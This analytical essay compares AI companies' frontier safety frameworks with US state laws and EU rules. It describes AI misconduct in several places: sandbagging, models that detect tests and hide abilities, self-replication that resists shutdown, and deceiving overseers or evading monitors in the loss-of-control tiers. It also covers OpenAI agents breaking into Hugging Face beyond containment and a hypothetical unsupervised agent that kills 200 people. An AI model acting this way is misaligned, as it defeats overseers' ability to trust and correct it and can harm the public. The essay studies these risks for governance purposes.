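The table applies the tests to five cases. OpenAI decided the outcomes in the first three rows but has not published a result for each test. The five passes for biological weapons follow from its rule that a tracked category must meet every test, and OpenAI has explained why it cannot fully study nuclear weapons. The author reached the remaining answers, and the outcomes in the last two rows, by applying OpenAI's wording.

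| Case | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked (OpenAI) |
| Political persuasion | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Arguable | Doubtful | Removed (OpenAI) |
| Help with nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Not fully, outside classified work | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Research category (OpenAI) |
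| Theft of weights by an employee | Yes | No | Depends on the model | Arguable | Yes | Not tracked (author) |
| A chatbot that harms a vulnerable user | Yes, for that user | Partly | Not in a single case | Arguable | Usually not, across many users | Not tracked (author) |

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research. Building one takes fissile material, special equipment and expertise that is mostly secret, so a model's advice may not help much. OpenAI also can't test that advice properly, because the law restricts the information it would need. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and checks that they refuse.

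The theft of model weights easily meets the last criterion, since nobody can recall a copied file. It fails on measurability because testing a model can show what a thief could do with it, but not whether an engineer will steal it.

If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager who talks to it every night to hurt himself, that one case, though terrible, is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But a chatbot with a very large number of users might contribute to many such cases, and the framework does not specify whether they count together. Even if they did, the company could notice the pattern and change the model before most of the harm occurred, so this kind of harm would probably still fail the fifth test.

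### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed, though it stressed that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. For example, it works on standards for showing where content came from and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical or biological attack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A persuasion test might not distinguish that ability from the ability to spread propaganda.

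Others thought the decision was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop tracking risks just as their models begin to approach them. Her worry has some basis because, as Coggins and colleagues note, OpenAI had rated o1 "medium" for persuasion, the highest score at which the old rules allowed a release. The change removed the possibility of a future "high" rating, but that does not show that OpenAI made it for that reason.

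The o1 score also shows that OpenAI had some way of measuring persuasion, so measurability can't be the whole explanation. Severity is a better one, though OpenAI applies it unevenly. It tracks self-improvement even though the severe harm would come later, through a loss of oversight. A manipulated election could also lead to severe harm later, through repression or war. OpenAI could answer that propaganda is an old problem that societies have ways to resist, whereas automated AI research would be new. That answer is fair for today's campaigns but much weaker for a model that could out-argue almost anyone, and without a threshold for persuasion, the framework sets no fixed point at which OpenAI would reconsider.

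Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets tiers of severity for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, which is probably right for influence operations. A single political post looks much the same whether a student or a propaganda office asked for it, and the difference may show only when hundreds of accounts start asking for similar posts. But monitoring can't help OpenAI decide whether to release the model. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, so at least one competitor thinks a threshold is workable.

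### Dangers that nobody can yet test for

Measurability is the most questionable of the five criteria. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds to the risk, the harm is severe, the path to it is credible, and the effects are fast or irreversible. Measurability is not among them. OpenAI has a practical reason to include it, since a threshold cannot trigger anything if no one can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the criterion can also exclude a plausible, severe and irreversible danger if researchers cannot yet measure it.

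In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this whole way of thinking. He believes a developer will fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially where models might copy themselves and operate on their own.

OpenAI's answer is its research categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five tests. There are five of them:

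- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model behaves differently in a test from how it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, spreads and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in security code
- nuclear and radiological weapons

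OpenAI promises to develop better accounts of these threats and better tests, and to publish summaries where it can. Some of the categories could affect a release even before they become tracked. For instance, if a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI finds that the model can undermine its safeguards, the framework's suggested response is to require safeguards that still work against that ability. For sandbagging, OpenAI may use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

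Mowshowitz's criticism gives OpenAI too little credit, because the company does act on dangers that it can't measure well and treats uncertainty about a test as a reason for more caution. But its responses to long-range autonomy and to undermined safeguards depend on a High or Critical rating in a tracked category. A model that seemed harmless in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would not trigger them, even if it were good at deceiving its overseers. Persuasion is not on the research list either, which Mowshowitz also criticised, so OpenAI made no promise in the framework to develop a better test for it.

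Measurement may also become harder as models improve. In December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that "measuring alignment is difficult", as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reported. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and stronger models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The company now combines such tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. If models learn to hide an ability, a tracked category could become less measurable just as it becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's second test, read literally, would then count against keeping that category on the list. OpenAI would surely keep it, which suggests that measurability should determine how a developer handles a danger, not whether the danger belongs in the framework.

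### Risks that are not capabilities

All five research categories describe what a model can do or tends to do, so they do not cover an employee who steals the weights or an engineer who sets up a test environment badly. Better tests of models would not make such engineering mistakes a tracked category.

A defender of the short list can reply that capability is still the right trigger for tighter security, because stolen weights matter much more if the model can hack into hospitals. OpenAI, for example, requires a set of security controls for every model that reaches its High capability threshold. This reply works well for theft, since the framework need not list thieves as a separate risk if the controls it requires are good enough to stop them.

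Tracking severe capabilities does not work for the case of the chatbot and the teenager. The risk there depends on how the model behaves with someone in distress, and a model could do great harm in such a conversation without being able to hack anything or design a pathogen. A High capability rating would therefore be the wrong warning for this risk. OpenAI has to deal with it elsewhere, and it does. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026. The day before, the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and care, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

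The rest of OpenAI's safety work is broad too. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The governance framework describes a plan for responding to safety incidents and mentions staff screening. By November, OpenAI believed that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model could use tools.

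The claim that other work covers the rest is largely true of OpenAI at the end of 2026, but it was less true in July. OpenAI significantly restructured its research systems only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the break-in was partly a failure of containment, which no threshold in the Preparedness Framework measures. Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. They found that OpenAI prioritised evaluation in only three, which suggests how much depends on this other work. The count exaggerates the gap, because it would make little sense to test a model before release for some categories, such as rising inequality. But the other 21 also include privacy, fraud and unsafe reliance on chatbots, and the public has to look outside the framework for any commitment on these.

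The best argument for the framework is that it makes a company decide in advance what would stop a release. That argument also applies to risks that don't depend on a model's capabilities. For example, OpenAI could decide in advance not to start a dangerous test until someone has checked the sandbox, or not to release a chatbot until it responds safely to people in distress. Its November safety reviews, which a model must pass before it moves to the next stage, partly do this without requiring a capability threshold for every risk.

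## The case for managing every serious risk a developer creates

OpenAI's safety reviews cover a short list of risks, with some added checks. Some researchers want AI developers to manage risk as airlines, nuclear plants and oil companies do instead. These companies try to identify everything that could go seriously wrong, including things they have never seen, and decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate. They also treat their own organisations as possible causes of accidents, because a tired mechanic or a manager who ignores bad news can cause a plane crash, just as a cracked engine part can.

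*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a paper led from the University of Oxford, divides the usual risk management process into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that manages hospitals' computer systems. In planning, the developer decides what the agent is for, which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, such as the agent deleting patient records, and estimates how likely each problem is and how bad it would be. It compares these estimates with the limit it set and adds safeguards until the risk falls below that limit.

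A harm that the company rules out during planning may never reach the people who do the analysis. For most products, the intended use narrows the search for harms. An infusion pump has one intended use, so its maker can list most of the ways it might hurt a patient. Ziosi and colleagues take their definition of frontier AI from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and many other experts. The definition covers systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks. Because these systems have no single intended use, the list of possible harms has no obvious end.

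What counts as a risk is also unclear. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a lost lawsuit or a missed launch would count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prioritize Guide 51 because they are mainly concerned with protecting people.

### A limit on total risk

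A company that follows this approach sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of less than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's framework quantifies severe harm but does not specify an acceptable probability of it.

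Suppose a developer adopts the 1 per cent limit and finds four ways in which its models could cause that much damage, each with a chance of 0.2 per cent a year. Together they take up about 0.8 percentage points of the limit, leaving about 0.2 for new products and for risks that nobody at the company has thought of. A developer cannot add up risks this way using capability thresholds, because it compares its model with each threshold separately. A model could stay just below every threshold and still carry more total risk than the company would accept if it added the risks up.

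### How twelve frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to write 65 criteria for assessing the twelve frameworks. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. A bare mention scored 10 per cent, and a moderately detailed commitment scored 50 per cent. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score.

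| Group | What earns points | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Covering known risks, looking for unknown ones, working out how each could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerance and measurable limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
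| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, internal challenge, audits, culture | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came just behind Anthropic with 33 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The final column is based on the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Its average across the four groups is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4, or about 54 per cent, so a company could reach that score by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion.

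Governance raises that figure the most. Board committees, risk officers and internal audits have a long history in other industries, and some AI companies already have good versions of them. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has a much lower ceiling. SaferAI's researchers suggest that companies may have failed to adopt known methods of governance, whereas methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If so, copying the nuclear industry would help AI companies more with governance than with risk analysis.

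Risk identification had the lowest median. Known risks make up 40 per cent of this group's score, unknown risks 20 per cent, and models of how harm might happen 40 per cent. OpenAI scored 63, 0 and 18 per cent on these, which gives 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 ≈ 32 per cent. It did well on known risks partly because it had published five criteria for its list. On unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored zero and none scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI had gone further in its 2023 framework, where it set up a workstream to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

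These scores are partly out of date. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and version 3.0 of Google's, which Google replaced in April. Anthropic earned 50 per cent, the joint highest score, for its promise to pause, which it has since dropped.

Other gradings rank the companies differently. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta only 5. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index also placed Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's team read only the frameworks, whereas the other two also considered evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models. The team disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

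### Everyday harms

A broad approach would also cover harms that are common and serious for the people affected but far too small to count as catastrophes. A student might use a model to make sexual images of a classmate without her consent. A government might use one to search through millions of private messages for critics. Neither fits easily on a list of risks built around mass deaths. When introducing the safety risks of frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues mention deceptive or harmful content and biased outputs alongside cyberattacks. They deliberately avoid a fixed list of risks because they are studying how companies find and manage them.

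SaferAI's assessment covers everyday harms less thoroughly than its long list of criteria might suggest. The criterion on known risks refers to broad catalogues of AI risks, but the risks it lists for chatbots are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control through automated research. Google DeepMind earned 75 per cent for coverage, the joint highest score, with a framework that has no category for intimate images or surveillance. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how companies plan for catastrophes rather than how well they handle other risks.

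Usage policies and content filters are a more natural place to deal with harms such as fake images. But the victims of those images are as entitled as anyone to know what the company has promised, who is responsible for keeping that promise, and what failure rate the company considers too high. The company could answer those questions in a separate public document just as well as in a longer safety framework, provided that someone in the company has to act on it.

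### Dangers nobody has listed

Even a very long list of risks contains only those people have thought of. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they think the frameworks are weakest on the risks that such a list misses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, published the essay as the authors' own view. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines she can detect and tries to get better at detecting them, but she also needs a way to avoid the ones she still can't detect. In their view, the frameworks do best at avoiding the dangers developers can detect and do almost nothing about those they can't.

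By one account, the oil industry distinguishes between known risks, which the company has documented, and unknown risks, which the company did not expect even if somebody there knew about them. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones, and management must then sign off on each risk or adopt a plan to reduce it. Nuclear plants have so many layers of protection that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.

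It can be reasonable to ask developers to manage unknown risks, because some precautions work whatever the danger turns out to be. A developer can't write a test for a danger it has never imagined, but it can give a new model to a few customers first, keep the model away from systems it does not need, and practise shutting it down quickly. NVIDIA was unusual among the twelve companies in promising regular safety drills.

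Collman and colleagues also object that companies treat a test result as if it were the model's true ability. They say Google should have written that models were "assessed as reaching" a critical level, rather than "reaching" it, because a model may be more capable than its test result shows if it hides what it can do or the testers miss something. They found a similar problem in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left untested carried substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk should still be counted in the total, with a higher uncertainty assigned to it.

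That criticism seems right, and it still holds even though at least four of the five frameworks they reviewed have been replaced, since the later assessment found much the same gap. They also expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would show continued development to be reckless. This wider conclusion is harder to accept on this evidence alone, because it rests largely on their belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. A reader who doubts that can still agree that developers should plan for dangers they haven't listed.

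### Safety culture as a source of risk

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that AI companies were not careful enough and should put more emphasis on safety expertise and research before building more capable systems.

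Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* summarises his argument that this method inherently allows failures, which may become more serious as models become more capable. He wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough planning and redundancy that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

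He thinks specific rules are not enough to fix this. Two companies with the same written rule about network connections may respond differently when an engineer notices, the evening before an important test, that someone has left a connection open. At one company she stops the test and her manager thanks her. At the other she reports the problem, but the test goes ahead because the launch is a week away.

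Before Robinson, Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, made a similar criticism, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, so their accounts need some caution. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also accepted the core of Robinson's criticism, that the AI field has not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done both in 2026, though a company willing to stop after an incident can still be careless beforehand.

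An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon called iterative deployment a massive success, and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through that process. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and now regrets helping to spread the idea, sensibly argues that developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but that releasing a product with flaws they already know about mostly just gets it out sooner.

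Mowshowitz agrees that determined people can get round any rule, but he thinks developers need rules, laws and culture together. He also doubts that even an airport's safety culture would be enough for superintelligence. Robinson himself wants new science as well as culture, to show that models will behave safely when nobody is watching. Developers don't yet have a method for showing this, and careful staff can't make up for the lack of one.

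Rules can also help create a culture. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic had promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts barring former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no promise against retaliation. An engineer who knows she can't lose her job for stopping a test is more likely to stop it. Robinson is probably right that culture determines whether people follow the rules under pressure, but a company that wants a better culture has to start by changing some rules.

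### Would a longer list dilute attention?

Ordinary risk management does not require a company to give every risk the same treatment. Defenders of short lists worry that a company that tracks everything will do nothing well, which is a good argument against equal treatment. But Ziosi and colleagues list proportionality among the principles of risk management, and ranking risks is one of its purposes. A common tool is the risk register, which records how large each risk is, who is responsible for it and what that person plans to do. An airline can enter both a crack in a wing and a slippery cabin step in its register, and spend a thousand times more on the wing.

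Some AI companies already do part of this. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA's scoring formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Writing down a risk and naming someone to watch it takes much less time and money than a laboratory study of biological weapons.

The objection does hold for the few people at the top. A board that receives two hundred risks every quarter will probably not study any of them properly, and a company that could halt a release over any entry in the register would soon stop taking that power seriously. Developers therefore still need to choose, from the full register, a short list of dangers that automatically reach the board or stop a launch.

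### Weak numbers

The demand for numbers is easier to criticize. No company in SaferAI's assessment earned any points for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, but it is hard to blame the companies entirely. An aircraft maker can test a part thousands of times and study decades of accidents. Nobody has comparable data on epidemics caused with the help of AI, and a model, unlike an aircraft part, might deliberately behave better during an inspection. Other industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, and AI developers can't wait for accidents to happen before managing these risks.

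Collman and colleagues reply that a company should state a number even if it is a guess, and then improve it, as they say NASA does. This is worth doing, if only because it can reveal how much experts disagree. Suppose one expert at a developer puts the yearly chance of a certain disaster at 0.01 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. The average, about 2.5 per cent, means very little, but the company has learned that its own experts disagree by a factor of 500, which it would not have discovered if both had written "acceptable". Such estimates can also show that a risk is clearly too high, but they can't establish that a model is safe, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use them for that purpose.

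The weakness is also much smaller for everyday harms, because they happen often enough to count. A developer can try ten thousand times to get a forbidden image out of its model, record how many attempts succeed, and track complaints after release. Everyday harms are the part of the broad approach that frameworks most often leave out, even though they are the easiest to measure.

### Scores for paperwork

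The strongest of the three objections is that companies may earn high scores for paperwork. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they judged whether a commitment appeared in the text, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They mention that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a report on the model's properties and tests. Companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may have better ideas, but they may also find it easier to promise things that nobody expects them to need soon.

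The problem is worst for culture, which is almost impossible to judge from a policy document. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, and so only 2.5 per cent of the total. If Robinson is right, that is far too little. But giving it more weight would have helped xAI, which came second on culture with 58 per cent, largely for statements about safety, possible staff surveys and promises to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI earned 90 per cent for both its advisory committee and its board oversight, but the man who led the drafting of its framework has since called the company's culture broken.

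The grades are more useful as a record of what companies have promised. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google set a threshold for AI research at progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The assessment marked Google down for both changes. Google's internal practice may not have changed, but outsiders could see that it had promised less.

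Someone has to look inside the company to learn what it does in practice. Many of the twelve frameworks mentioned some outside review, but none promised to let evaluators report their findings without interference. METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report came closer. To assess culture, an outside reviewer would have to go beyond documents and ask staff what happened the last time one of them tried to stop a test.

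## The case for letting the law set the scope

SaferAI could give a company a low grade for leaving a risk out of its framework, but it could not make the company add it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, and neither needed outside permission. People who favour regulation see this as the system's basic fault. A developer that writes its own list of risks has an interest in a list that won't delay its products, and the people an omission might hurt have no say in what the list includes.

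California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took this position on 18 November 2026, when he published recommendations drawn up with four outside experts. Under the recommendations, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for every AI company, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. All of this would need new legislation.

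Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's AI safety law in the state House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He said governments built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone. The comparison is fair on scope, because airlines don't decide whether engine failure counts as a safety risk.

A law also applies to companies that would rather make no commitments. When California's legislature passed Senate Bill 53, it noted that publishing a framework was already good practice in the industry, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. According to METR, only twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025.

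### What the American state laws require

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in that incident:

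- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information already publicly available in similar form, harm from lawful activities of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

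California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of internal use. Developers set their own thresholds and have to describe them, so a company with very lenient thresholds could still cover the topic. The legislature decided which subjects a framework must address but left the standards to the developers, which is much less than Newsom's experts now want.

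The company must then follow its framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow it, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

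New York's RAISE Act has almost the same scope. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics. It is slightly stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. It also creates an office, funded by the large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports.

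Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied, which is a narrower question than whether it chose sensible thresholds.

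| Rule | Applies from | Who is covered | Risks covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Catastrophic risk, as defined above | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
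| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same computing and revenue limits | Virtually identical | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
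| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies that volunteered | Areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking | None |

The three states' laws use computing and revenue limits to determine which developers need a framework. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company may commit more than one violation, however, and the attorney general can also use other laws. California's November 2026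 suit against OpenAI, for example, alleged unfair competition and public nuisance, as KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported.

### The European list

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one.

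The Code lists four systemic risks that a signatory's framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American laws cover the first three in some form but do not list manipulation, so a company operating only in the United States could leave it out.

European fines can also be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

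### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

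The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

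The accord is broader than the state laws in one respect. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text, which commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses, so it would clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody died.

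Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord, though, and each company picks its own auditor. The signatories accept that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. If Congress did so, the ban on unintended hacking would be the part most worth keeping, because it covers a failure developers have already had.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a good test of what legal duties can change, because the company already had its Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document that the company keeps for the EU Code.

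| Point | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm figure | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Named risk; tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
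| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Part of a named risk, but no tier of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Named risk; tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Related abilities are research categories | Named risk with three tiers, mostly exploratory |
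| Harmful manipulation | Removed | Named risk without working tiers |
| Internal use | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI uses them | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |
| Development of the most dangerous models | Halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May continue if the residual risk is acceptable |

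The most obvious gain is a broader list of risks. It includes manipulation again, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion. Several abilities that OpenAI had only promised to study, such as deceiving overseers and evading monitoring, now belong to a named risk with tiers. The EU Code probably accounts for the return of manipulation, which is on the European list but not the Californian one. Loss of control is on both.

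The new tiers for loss of control are still rough. At tier 2, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and hides so well that monitoring can't rule out evasion. A model might easily do expert work but be bad at hiding. It would then be too capable for tier 1, which is for models that fall short of experts, and not deceptive enough for tier 2.

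The harm threshold fell at least twentyfold for deaths and at least a hundredfold for damage, but the tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks hardly moved. If OpenAI had worked backwards from 50 deaths instead of thousands, it might have set some of these tiers lower. It may also have concluded that the same abilities lead to disasters of both sizes, which is plausible for a pathogen, since an attacker can't easily control how far it spreads. The governance framework does not explain why the tiers changed so little.

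### An incident with 200 deaths

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to test its own network. With nobody supervising it, the agent leaves the part of the network it is supposed to test and attacks the computers that dispatch ambulances across the region. Two hundred patients die before help reaches them, and repairs cost $300 million.

A cyberattack that kills 200 people and causes $300 million in damage meets SB 53's definition if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, because more than 50 people have died in a single incident. If the developer could have foreseen a material risk of such an event, it had a catastrophic risk to assess and manage. The same event falls well short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

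The Preparedness Framework might still have helped, because a model that can carry out such an attack alone may well have reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI would then have had to add safeguards whatever the death toll. The lower legal figure matters more if the model was mediocre at hacking and happened to find a badly protected system. Such a model would not have reached any capability threshold, but the developer would still have had a legal reason to ask what its agents might do without supervision.

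If a criminal directed the same attack and approved each step, SB 53's wording on cyberattacks would no longer cover it, because there would be meaningful human oversight, even though the human is the attacker. Unless the model also evaded someone's control, those 200 deaths would also fall outside the legal definition. The governance framework would cover the attack, since its cyber category includes models that help malicious people carry out large attacks.

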